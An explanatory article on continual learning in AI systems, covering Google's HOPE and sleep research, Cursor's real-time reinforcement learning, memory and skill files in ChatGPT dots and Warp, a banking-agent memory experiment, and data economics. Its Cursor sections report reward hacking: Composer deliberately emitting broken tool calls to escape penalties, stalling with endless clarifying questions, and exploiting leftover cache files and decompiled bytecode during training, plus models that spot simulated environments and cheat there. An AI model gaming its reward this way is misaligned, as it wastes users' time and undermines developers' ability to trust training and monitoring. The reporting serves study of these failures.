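The language result is good evidence that learning at several speeds reduces forgetting. But it involved only two lessons, and the researchers chose them, put them in order and supplied the material. A model learning on the job would have to work out which of the day's events contain a lesson, as an employee does.

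Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, made a similar criticism. He told Transformer that Nested Learning still relies on people feeding the model neatly packaged data. He also said the idea was not new and that the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He warned that a model with several learning systems running at once can become very hard to control, because when something goes wrong it is difficult to tell which part caused the mistake.

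The roboticist Chris Paxton thought HOPE still seemed "far from use on anything more than toy tasks" because of its small scale. It has at most 1.3 billion parameters, while outsiders estimate that Gemini 3 Pro has around a trillion. His objection leaves out the modified Llama models, the larger of which had about six times as many parameters as the largest HOPE. But even that model is tiny next to a leading commercial one, and sorting bank queries is a much narrower task than doing a job.

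Google's announcement, *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), presents the approach as a way to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. The paper itself is more careful and concludes that forgetting is not "solved" in general, because a network with limited capacity has to give something up to make room for new information. When an investor asked Ali Behrouz, the lead author, how far his results went towards continual learning, he replied that they might be enough, "but I doubt that."

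### What the researchers added in 2026

Behrouz's next paper, *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), explains some of those doubts. It says that HOPE's updates only "postpone" forgetting. The slower blocks store new knowledge in the same form as the faster ones, without condensing it, so the network eventually runs out of room. The updates also favour whatever the model recalls often, and because they depend only on the current context, they don't connect a new fact with what the model already knows.

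The proposed remedy is to take the model offline from time to time for a two-stage "sleep". In the first stage, the program activates weights in the slower blocks that were previously switched off. It then uses the smaller model, without these weights, to train the larger one that includes them, a form of distillation that partly resembles the self-distillation Patel hopes for. The old weights stay stable while the new ones learn. In the second stage, called dreaming, the model writes its own practice material and trains on it by reinforcement learning, without human supervision.

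The researchers report that sleep helped in tests of absorbing facts, learning from a few examples, understanding long texts and continual learning. The design deals with the shortage of room directly by adding weights every time the model sleeps, but the model then takes steadily more computing power to run. Dreaming is also risky, because a model that has learned something wrong during use could write practice material containing the same mistake and then train itself to repeat it.

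This approach would also end the separation between training and use. Behrouz and colleagues argue that a continual learner should have only waking and sleeping periods, with no separate periods for training and testing. After its first sleep period, the model would no longer have the weights its developer tested.

The other follow-up, *VisionHOPE*, appeared in September 2026 and shows that parts of the design are hard to move to new settings. In a language model, the task provides a signal for training the multi-speed blocks. *VisionHOPE* notes that an image model would need an additional learning objective for them, which someone would have to choose.

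Work in 2026 mostly extended the method. There is no public sign that Google has trained a HOPE model anywhere near the size of Gemini, the experiment that would answer Paxton.

### Does any Google product use these designs?

Google has not announced a product that uses Titans or HOPE, and its descriptions of its models suggest that they don't update themselves during use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes the model as a mixture-of-experts transformer, which uses only some of its weights for each token but doesn't change them in doing so. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists standard and mixture-of-experts designs with up to 31 billion parameters for Gemma 4, Google's family of open models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* page describes the 12-billion-parameter version as a single decoder-only transformer, the usual design for an LLM.

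This doesn't settle the matter for the newest models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page now lists Gemini 4 Argon, and a short public description could leave out a memory module. Better evidence comes from the inventors, Behrouz and Mirrokni, who introduced the sleep method on 27 October 2026 in the Google Research blog post *The sleep framework*. They wrote that LLMs "remain largely static" after deployment. They would be unlikely to write this if Google's main product were no longer static.

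Google's leaders may not all want the same thing, either. In *对话Gemini负责人* (2026), an interview published in June by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, agrees with Hassabis that today's models still can't keep learning from real experience. But for remembering individual users, he prefers a personal knowledge base, organized like a file system, to training separate weights for each person.

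## Cursor's coding model, retrained on its users every few hours

Cursor already uses models that learn from their users in its commercial code editor. It has trained two models this way and now calls the method real-time reinforcement learning. Cursor calculates each update to the weights on separate machines, then replaces the old checkpoint with the new one. The changes last, but the model doesn't update itself during a conversation as Titans does.

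### Teaching Cursor Tab when to stay quiet

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a small, fast model that predicts a programmer's next edit. If a programmer at the freight company changes the date format in one function, Tab might suggest the same change in the next. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Cursor therefore has a lot of data on which suggestions people want.

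Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes even a perfect model couldn't guess what the programmer will do next. In those cases Tab should show nothing. One way is to add a separate filter. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot used a simple statistical model with 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if this filter's score fell below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to learn when to show nothing, so it gave the model a reward for each decision.

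Jackson and colleagues explain the idea with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, which is better than silence. At 10% it loses 0.15, so silence is better. A model that maximizes this reward therefore makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. Cursor can choose a different threshold by changing the two numbers. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab can jump to another place in the code and suggest more.

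Nobody tells Tab what p is, so it has to learn from what users do. Cursor trains it with a policy gradient method, where "policy" means the model's rule for choosing what to do. Suppose Tab shows a certain kind of suggestion with probability q. Its average reward is q(p − 0.25), which rises with q if p is above 25% and falls if p is below it. Training should push q up in the first case and down in the second. The general formula does this for all the weights at once:

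∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇ log π_θ(a | s)].

Here J is the average reward, s is the state of the user's code, a is what the model did, R is the reward it received, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability that a model with weights θ does a in state s. For each suggestion a user saw, the training program calculates which change to the weights would make that suggestion more likely, and multiplies the change by the reward. A rejected suggestion has a negative reward, so the change makes it less likely. The E means the program averages over many examples.

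That average has to cover the current model's actions, and data that meets this condition is called on-policy. Suppose an old version of Tab often suggested unwanted comments, and an update stopped this. Training on the old rejections would still discourage something the model no longer does, and those rejections would contain no information about the suggestions it makes instead. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to find out how people react to it. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

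The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all the benefit came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected. Tab had become better at choosing when to make a suggestion, which is what the reward was for, but the figures don't show that it had become better at predicting code.

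### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer is a much larger model that works as an agent. It can read a project's files, run commands and edit code in many places to complete a task. In March 2026, Cursor described how it uses real-time reinforcement learning on Composer, according to the online course publisher Daily Dose of DS.

Each cycle starts in the editor, where software turns users' reactions into data. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current checkpoint and reduces them to rewards. The training program then calculates how to adjust all the model's weights, not just a small adapter. Cursor tests the new version before release because it could be worse in unexpected ways. The tests include CursorBench, which the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as tasks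 taken from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. If the tests show no significant loss of ability, Cursor releases the new checkpoint to users.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day, far more often than the review schedules in most developers' safety policies are designed for. Cursor works this quickly mainly to keep the data on-policy, meaning generated by the same version of the model that is being trained, or very close to it. Even fresh user reactions are a noisy signal, so training needs large batches of them. Older data would also make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

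Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with people who used Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model. It ran an A/B test, giving some users the new version and others the old. With the new version, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and latency (the delay before a response) was 10.3% lower.

These gains are modest and hard to judge, because Jackson and colleagues don't report how many users were in the test or how long it ran. The training probably rewards something close to the first two measures, so an improvement in them is weak evidence that the code got better. For example, the share of edits that survive would rise if the model avoided difficult edits.

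Ordinary training seems to have achieved much more over the same period. Composer 1.5 scored 44.2% on CursorBench, and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. According to the technical report, the improvement came from further pretraining on code and reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. Benchmark scores can't be compared directly with A/B test results, but the live loop looks more like a way to make small adjustments between major versions than a replacement for them.

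### Why Cursor trains on real users

Cursor's technical argument starts from the observation by Jackson and colleagues that it is "much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it." Developers usually train coding models in artificial environments that imitate a programmer's computer, and these can be very close copies. For Composer 2, Cursor gave each practice session its own virtual machine and connected it to a duplicate of the system that serves real customers. But a real session also includes a person who gives instructions and reacts to the results.

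The technical report gives the typical length of a task description in CursorBench as 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks it examines. Programmers leave a lot unsaid when they ask for help. A simulated user would have to invent the missing intentions, and a model trained on those inventions could learn to satisfy intentions that real users don't have.

In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said another reason to distrust simulations is that the model can sometimes tell it is in a fake environment and then tries tricks that earn a higher reward there. When the model trains on real sessions, it learns in the same environment where people use it.

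Simulation also has advantages. A developer can run the same task many times, compare the attempts, and check each one with automatic tests. Real users make the training more realistic, but they judge less consistently, and a customer normally sees only one attempt and judges it by whatever they happen to notice.

Cursor also had commercial reasons. Use of coding models had grown 10- to 100-fold, and Cursor wanted to train better models on the resulting trillions of tokens. It also wanted a cheaper model. Cassano argues that a model, like a storage drive, has limited space, so a smaller one can do the job if Cursor uses all of that space for software engineering in its own editor. Cassano says Composer costs about a tenth as much as Anthropic's Opus.

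Cursor also had reason to rely less on OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell it models while offering competing coding agents. Bloomberg's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026) presented Composer 2 as an attempt to keep pace with both. Cursor's record of how millions of edits turned out could give it a lasting business advantage over new competitors, which don't have that data.

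### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Cursor's reward is based on how users react to the model's work, and a model can increase its reward without doing better work. This is called reward hacking, and Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer.

The first involved tool calls, the structured commands that an agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally threw out any example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to produce a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because it would then never receive a negative reward.

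An example with invented numbers shows why broken calls gave the model an advantage. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 20% chance of completing a hard task. An honest attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns 0 because Cursor discards the example. Training made honest attempts at hard tasks less likely. Since the probabilities of all the model's options must add up to 1, broken calls, which escaped the penalty, became more likely without needing a direct reward. This could happen without the model understanding Cursor's data pipeline.

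Tab learned to stay quiet through the same arithmetic. Making no suggestion always scored zero, and Cursor wanted the model to do that when it would otherwise make a bad suggestion. With Composer, Cursor had accidentally let broken tool calls score zero. It fixed the problem by counting them as negative examples.

The second case was harder to fix because it involved behaviour that is often useful. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Suppose the freight company's programmer asks Composer to change the date format throughout the invoicing system. It would be sensible for Composer to ask whether this includes American suppliers. But if it kept asking questions and never edited the code, it would protect its score while wasting the programmer's time.

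Cursor wants the model to ask when an instruction is ambiguous, so it couldn't simply penalize questions. But nothing in the reward made the model start editing again once it had asked enough. Jackson and colleagues write that without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize that share.

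### Do real users make reward hacking harder to hide?

Jackson and colleagues accept that real-time training gives a model more opportunities to cheat, because every step from data collection to the calculation of rewards may contain a weakness. But they think cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, it just produces a higher score. Real users will object if they don't get what they wanted, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report."

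They say that raising the reward produces a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, and their argument depends on that condition. Reward hacking happens when the condition fails. Users may well be unhappy with a model that asks endless questions, but their unhappiness corrects the model only if the reward reflects it, and in this case the reward didn't reflect it enough.

The two examples give little support to the idea that users expose the problem. Cursor caught the clarifying questions by monitoring how often the model edited code, and a fall in that rate is also visible in a simulation if someone monitors it. Cursor doesn't explain in its post how it discovered the broken tool calls.

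Cursor has also caught cheating in simulated tasks that involved no customers. For its next model, Composer 2.5, it created practice tasks by deleting a feature from a working program and asking the model to rebuild it. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the description of a deleted function. In another case, it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a program, to reconstruct the interface (API) to third-party software. Cursor found both cases with the help of AI agents that monitor training.

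Real users probably do help correct faults that they notice quickly and dislike, but they help much less with faults they can't see. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, while a security hole may take months to be noticed. In the meantime the programmer is satisfied and keeps the edit, so training rewards the model for flawed work. If training makes such edits more common, both user measures in Cursor's A/B test could improve. Training also relies mainly on data from people who keep using Cursor, since those who give up on it stop producing data.

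Finding hacks this way also affects customers, who get the broken tool calls and pointless questions until somebody fixes the reward. When a model cheats in a simulation, it wastes the developer's computing power instead.

### One model for every customer

Composer's training loop meets part of the definition of continual learning, since it makes lasting improvements from experience after release. But it is very different from a person learning a job. A new programmer at the freight company gets to know one set of colleagues, one codebase and one way of writing dates, while Cursor trains Composer on the combined reactions of all its users and gives everyone the same model.

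If the freight company's programmer corrects a date in the morning, Cursor combines that reaction with billions of tokens from other people. It may contribute to a slightly better model by the evening, but the model won't have learned the company's rule. The reward also records only that the response went badly, and leaves out the programmer's explanation of what to do next time, "we put the day first". Cursor's system is closer to a small version of Patel's "hive mind", in which many copies of a model send what they learn to a shared one.

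What Composer learns from its users is also less likely to last than what an employee learns on the job. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, rather than from an earlier Composer, so any changes that live training had made to a previous model's weights didn't pass directly to its successor. Cursor could carry the lessons forward by reusing the data or improving its rewards and tests, but it had to train them into each major version again.

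Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organizations, or to types of work where coding habits differ from the norm. Real-time training suits this in principle, because Cursor could compute the rewards from one company's programmers alone. The model would then learn what those programmers accept, including preferences nobody has written down.

The difficulty is the amount of data, because the present loop needs large batches to find a signal among noisy reactions. A customer that produces a thousandth of Cursor's traffic would take about seven months to generate as much data as the whole user base generates in five hours. By then, most of that data would come from an outdated version of the model. Cursor could group similar customers together, or find a method that learns more from each interaction, the sample efficiency that Patel considers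 essential. Cursor would also need the customer's permission to train on its code.

### Cursor and its rivals since March 2026

Cursor's later announcements are mostly about ordinary training. Composer 2.5, which followed in May, used 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2. It also used a form of the on-policy self-distillation that Patel hopes will lead to learning on the job. When the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist, Cursor inserted a hint at that point in the text listing the available tools. The copy of the model that could read the hint then served as the teacher for the copy that couldn't. This corrected one mistake in a session that might contain hundreds of tool calls. But Cursor did this during training, using hints it had constructed itself rather than corrections from customers.

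SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, agreed to buy Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in stock, Fortune (2026) reported in June. SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. The purchase gave Cursor access to far more computing power, and Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that the deal was complete.

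The two companies had released a joint model, Grok 4.5, in July. Its training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, which captured a wide range of users' interactions with code and software tools, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*. This is a slower way to learn from customers, because their work improves the next model, which reaches them as an ordinary release. The training data also accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's code, which gave Grok 4.5 an unfair advantage on CursorBench. Cursor left that score out of its results and began a larger update of the benchmark. The mistake matters for real-time training too, because CursorBench is one of the tests Cursor uses to decide whether a new Composer checkpoint goes to users.

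That announcement doesn't mention the five-hour loop, and neither does the one for Composer 2.5 or Cursor's August announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.6*, so it's unclear whether Cursor still uses the loop. Composer's future is also uncertain. Cursor hasn't released Composer 3, and some customers worry that Grok will replace Composer. In the forum thread *Please release Composer 3 soon*, a Cursor employee replied that the company still supports Composer 2.5 and plans more models of that size.

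Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. OpenAI had planned to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November but extended the deadline without announcing a new one, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Cursor's wish to depend less on its competitors now looks justified.

At least one smaller rival has made rapid progress too. In July, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released a model it had built by applying reinforcement learning to a newer version of Kimi. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-1.7*, report that it solved 42.3% of tasks in Cognition's own FrontierCode benchmark, against 25.6% for Composer 2.5. On the public Terminal-Bench 2.1, the gap was smaller, 81.5% to 76.0%. They attribute the gains to better infrastructure and data, more stable training,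 and new techniques for long tasks.

Those long tasks may be a problem for real-time training. *Introducing Grok 4.7* (SpaceXAI, September 2026) describes training weighted towards problems that take many hours. Jackson and colleagues had expected agents to take on longer tasks. They thought feedback would become less frequent but clearer, because users would judge finished work instead of single edits. But if an agent works for eight hours and Cursor releases a new checkpoint every five, Cursor will have replaced the model before the user has judged its work. It would then have to release checkpoints less often or train on data that is no longer on-policy.

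## Agents that learn through memory and skill files

Cursor needs billions of tokens of user reactions to compute one update to Composer. An assistant that stores its lessons as text can learn from a single correction without any change to the model's weights, and the lesson can stay with the customer who gave it. The main products that work this way differ in what they store and how much control people have over it.

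| | What it stores | When the model reads it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT memory | Facts, preferences and plans from a user's past chats | In new conversations | A background process, and the user through a summary page |
| Dots (OpenAI's always-on agents) | ChatGPT memory, plus how the user likes to work | While working on the user's tasks | The user, through feedback and rules |
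| Skill file | Instructions for one kind of task | When an agent does that task | Anyone with permission to edit the file |

### ChatGPT's memory

When OpenAI introduced memory in April 2024, ChatGPT saved a note only if it got a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, these notes tended to go out of date. A year later the company added a background process, called dreaming, which goes through a user's past chats and works out what to remember. (Behrouz and colleagues use the same word for a method that retrains a model's weights, but OpenAI's process only updates the stored memory.)

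OpenAI began releasing a stronger version of ChatGPT's memory on 4 June 2026, as Bonifacic reported in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. After a user's planned trip to Singapore, for example, a process called dreaming changes the memory to say that the user went there in July 2026, and ChatGPT goes back to recommending restaurants near the user's home. OpenAI reports improvements on its tests of whether ChatGPT recalls facts about a user, follows preferences such as a vegetarian diet, and takes account of the passing of time. These tests measure memory, so they don't show whether ChatGPT gets better at a job.

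ChatGPT's memory gives users only part of the control they have over an ordinary file of notes. They can read a summary of the memory, correct it, and tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up. But Caswell (2026), in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, reports that the profile can include things the user never typed, and that OpenAI admits users can't see all of it. Deleting a chat also doesn't immediately delete what ChatGPT learned from it. Rojas (2026), in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation*, found in OpenAI's help pages that the memory summary can remain for another 30 days.

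Anthropic offers memory for Claude too. Its coding agent, Claude Code, also loads a plain text file of instructions at the start of each session, and users can edit any line of the file.

### Dots

OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026. A dot is an agent inside ChatGPT with its own cloud computer, so it can keep working when the user's laptop is closed. It starts with context from ChatGPT memory and learns how its user likes to work, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. The user decides what it can do on its own and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), says that dots run on GPT-6 Astra and learn continuously from feedback. Since OpenAI describes a single model behind all dots, this learning presumably happens in stored text rather than in the weights.

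For *Vibe Check*, Shipper (2026) tested a dot for a few days before the launch. It became his main way of using ChatGPT, but it dropped messages and had trouble with permissions, and he advised most people to wait a week or two. While he was rescheduling a flight, the dot warned him that the new time clashed with a meeting request he hadn't read. The warning was useful, but it depended on access to that day's messages, not on anything the dot had learned the week before. The test was also too short to show whether a dot improves with experience.

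On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide and turned them on by default for Enterprise customers, as it announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

In the week of the launch, OpenAI also shelved a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the decision to slightly weaker results in some of the company's tests. A developer can hold back a model after testing it, but a dot learns from its user after those tests, and what it learns differs from one user to the next. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check that OpenAI runs before dots act, which could stop some of the harm from a bad lesson.

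### How Warp turns a correction into a skill

Skill files are easier to follow than ChatGPT's memory because every change is visible. Warp, a company that makes software for programmers and builds on Claude, started using them to fix its code-review agent after engineers complained that it made unhelpful comments. Segner (2026) explains in *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* that staff had been rewriting the agent's instructions by hand, but this took too much work, and feedback usually disappeared when a session ended.

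In *How to build a self-improvement loop for your Skills*, founder Zach Lloyd describes how Warp uses two agents, each with its own skill file. The first agent sorts incoming bug reports and feature requests.

1. Someone files a feature request on GitHub, the website where Warp manages its code. This automatically starts the triage agent, which reads its skill file and labels the request "ready to implement".
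2. A human reviewer disagrees and changes the label to "needs info". The reviewer adds a comment explaining that it's unclear whether the feature should come with a setting.
3. Once a day, the second agent looks through the triage agent's recent work and finds the changed label and the comment.
4. The second agent drafts a small edit to the triage skill file and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that other people can inspect.
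5. A person reviews the edit and merges it into the file.
6. When the next request arrives, the triage agent reads the revised file.

If the new instruction causes mistakes, people correct them the same way, and the second agent can propose rewording or deleting the instruction. GitHub also keeps old versions of the file, so the team can restore one.

The fourth step is the hardest because the agent has to turn a comment about one case into a rule for others. In another case Segner describes, the triage agent failed to label an issue "ready to spec", meaning people can start planning the work. After a maintainer explained why the label belonged there, the second agent proposed using it whenever an issue describes a real problem, even if nobody has settled what the feature should look like. A narrower rule might never apply again, and a broader one could put the label on half-formed ideas.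 The freight company's assistant would face the same choice when deciding whether "day first" covers invoices from American suppliers.

Warp advises people to write principles instead of detailed rules, and to explain the reason for each so that the agent can handle cases nobody foresaw. Warp also makes feedback easy to give. An agent called Buzz recommends how to respond to each mention and drafts replies, and the team picks an emoji that shows what they actually did. Buzz compares these reactions with its recommendations once a day and updates its skill files, according to Warp's *Agents Need Feedback Loops, Not Perfect Prompts*.

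Warp tells its customers to assume that some feedback will be wrong. They can limit whose comments count, and they should have a person review every edit. Warp's *Build a self-improving agent* stresses that the second agent proposes changes and never applies them silently. Without review, a bad lesson would affect every later run until somebody noticed. But a company with hundreds of agents would have a lot of edits to read, and reviewers who approve nearly everything may stop reading carefully.

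Segner's article, published on Anthropic's website for Claude, shows how to build such a system. It gives no figures from before and after the change, so it provides little evidence of how much the agents improved.

### "Learning on the Job", a test of written lessons

A July 2026 experiment by Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), reported in *Learning on the Job*, provides better evidence. All three work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested. They therefore had an interest in a good result, but they released their data.

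The agent played a bank's customer-service representative in 97 tasks from a public benchmark called τ-bench. Another model, GPT-5.2, played the customer, with a personality and goal hidden from the agent. The agent had to find the bank's rules by searching about 700 policy documents. It could look up and change records in a database, and it succeeded if the database ended up in exactly the right state. Leading models had succeeded only about 25% of the time.

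The agent attempted every task four times, finishing a full round of all 97 before starting the next. Tablan and colleagues compared three conditions:

- In the baseline, the agent could search the policy documents but kept nothing from one attempt to the next.
- With verdicts, it also learned after each attempt whether it had succeeded, and wrote its own lesson from that.
- With corrections, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

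The agent wrote its lessons only after a conversation had ended, so that it couldn't save a confident mistake halfway through. Each main lesson took the form "WHEN the customer's situation is this, THEN do that". If the agent was told only that it had failed, it could record what to avoid but not guess at the right answer. If it was given corrections, a program rejected any lesson that left out an important detail, such as the name of a bank card. Requiring such detail is nearly the opposite of Warp's advice to write principles, probably because one wrong value makes a banking task fail, while a code reviewer needs judgement. In later rounds, the software reminded the agent to search the memory but never inserted the right lesson.

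Tablan and colleagues tested Mistral Large, a model that companies can run on their own computers, under all three conditions, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 under two of them. They then let each model read the lessons the other had written from corrections, without adding any of its own.

| Model | Help beyond the policy documents | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
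| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 of 97 |
| Mistral Large | Own lessons from verdicts | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Own lessons from corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large | Sonnet's lessons | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Own lessons from corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral's lessons | 31.4% | 46 |

Corrections raised Mistral Large's success rate to 2.6 times the baseline, and verdicts alone raised it to 1.6 times. Sonnet had a higher baseline, and corrections raised its rate to 1.6 times that. These averages include the first round, when the agent had not yet learned anything about the task. By the fourth round, Mistral Large solved 23 tasks with corrections and 7 without memory, and Sonnet with corrections had gone from 26 tasks to 48.

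Of the 84 tasks that Mistral Large never solved in the baseline, it solved 22 at least once with corrections. Not all of these are due to memory. It solved three of them in the first round, before it had received any correction on them, and a second run of the baseline would probably have solved a few by chance too. The agent failed the other 62 tasks every time, even though it had received the correct sequence of actions for each. It may not have found the lesson, recognized that it applied, or carried it out correctly.

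The lessons also helped a different model. Mistral Large did better with Sonnet's lessons than with its own, and slightly better than Sonnet did with none. This was mostly because Sonnet had solved many more of the tasks that Mistral Large found impossible. When each model used the other's lessons, it succeeded in just under a third of its attempts at tasks that only the other had solved alone. Sonnet had only seven such tasks, so its figure is very uncertain. A company could still conclude that it can change models and keep much of what its agents have learned.

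The agent saw the same 97 tasks four times, so it may have just been storing the answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaved differently each time, so the agent had to recognize the situation, and that lessons another model can use must be fairly general. The first argument is good, but the second is weaker because both models faced the same tasks and the lessons came from the official solutions.

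The first round better indicates whether lessons carry over to new tasks. By the later tasks in that round, the agent's memory already contained lessons from dozens of others, but it did about as well as an agent with no memory, so lessons from one task apparently gave little help with the next. Tablan and colleagues may be right that this is because each task in the benchmark depends on a different rule. Still, they showed only that an agent can learn to handle cases that come up again. They didn't show that it gets better at handling unfamiliar requests, as a bank clerk does with experience.

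Their feedback was also unrealistically good. The verdicts and corrections were always right and arrived immediately, while a real customer may complain weeks later, about the wrong thing, or not at all.

### What goes wrong with written lessons

A stored lesson helps only if the agent finds it and follows it. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) lists retrieving the wrong memory as one way a fluent answer can be wrong, and Warp reports that agents commonly ignore human guidance. In the banking experiment, Mistral Large repeated a success in the next round 65% of the time with corrections, only slightly more than the 61% without memory. Sonnet's rate was 83% with corrections and 70% without memory. Better models therefore seem to make better use of their notes, so this problem should shrink as models improve.

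Better models may also write better notes. In November 2026 Anthropic published a report on agent memory in which two models played the video game *Pokémon Red*. According to Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, one model kept 413 memory files and won one badge, while the other kept nine files and won four. The second model may have been better at the game, but searching 413 files would be a burden for any player.

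Reading notes also costs money, because the model has to process them again in every session. If the freight company wrote 10,000 rules of 20 tokens each, loading them all would take 200,000 tokens, a fifth of Anthropic's largest context window. The agent could search for the relevant rules instead, but it might miss one. As a compromise, Warp keeps each skill file short and has it refer to other files, which the agent opens only when it needs them. Costs are also falling. OpenAI recently cut the computing power needed to provide dreaming to free users to about a fifth of what it was.

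Better models help much less with lessons that have gone out of date. Illingworth had told a tool that collects research for him to bring only peer-reviewed work. Much of the best material in his field then began to appear as preprints and company reports, and for months the tool left it out. It showed no error message because it was doing what he had asked. A smarter model might have prompted him to check whether the rule still made sense, but no model can account for a change that nobody recorded, such as the freight company switching customs brokers last week.

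Changing the weights would not solve this. Abbas and colleagues argue that frequently changing information, such as a supplier's return policy, belongs in documents that people can inspect and replace.

Skills that people can't put into words are a harder problem. Lloyd told Segner that the most useful feedback explains what was wrong and why, and experts can't always say why. Buzz partly addresses this by inferring lessons from what the team did, and a better model could infer more from the same reactions. But it still has to express each lesson in words that a later session can follow. For the biologist who recognizes macrophages by sight, saving a hundred labelled images and having the agent look at them again before each new slide might work better, though processing those images every time would add to the cost.

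## Customer-specific learning, switching costs and the data flywheel

The biologist with a hundred labelled images of macrophages could take them to a different AI supplier. But if her current supplier had trained the skill into a model's weights, she would lose it by switching and have to teach the next model from the beginning. Where a system stores what it learns therefore affects who can profit from it, and developers have two separate commercial reasons to want systems that learn.

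The first is the data flywheel, in which people's use of a product produces data that improves it, and the better product attracts more users. In Cursor's training loop, for example, every user's reactions improve the model that all of them share. The second is the switching cost, meaning what a customer loses or pays when it changes supplier. After a year of corrections, an assistant has learned how the freight company writes dates and which customs broker the company prefers. A rival's assistant would have to learn this from scratch, even if it was otherwise better.

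In *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright (2023) call the first kind "across-user learning" and the second "within-user learning". Across-user learning helps a supplier win new customers because it makes the product better on their first day. Within-user learning makes existing customers reluctant to leave, but it doesn't help win new ones, since a bakery gains nothing from the freight company's date rule. A contract that forbids training on a customer's data stops the flywheel for that customer, but it may still let the supplier keep notes for that customer alone.

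### When the advantage lasts

Hagiu and Wright argue in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* that people usually "grossly overestimate" the advantage a company gains from having more customer data. Many executives and investors expect that advantage to keep growing. Hagiu and Wright give their reasons in *Is knowledge power?*, a summary of their research, and most of these reasons apply to AI agents.

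A supplier's lead from having more of a customer's data depends on how quickly extra data loses its value. A smart thermostat soon learns when its owner likes the house warm, and then has little left to learn. As an illustration, if a product had learned a share 1 − e⁻ⁿ of everything it could from a customer after n months, it would have learned 63% after one month and 95% after three. A supplier with three years of data would then be barely ahead of one with three months. Learning house rules about dates and file names probably follows a similar curve.

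Rare cases can keep the curve rising for much longer. Hagiu and Wright give the example of driver-assistance systems, where moving from 99% to 99.99% accuracy takes an enormous amount of driving but is worth a great deal because the remaining errors can kill people. If the freight company's worst losses come from unusual customs disputes, its agent could still be learning valuable things in its third year. But this works only if old lessons stay true, and a long record of past disputes loses much of its value when customs rules change every few months.

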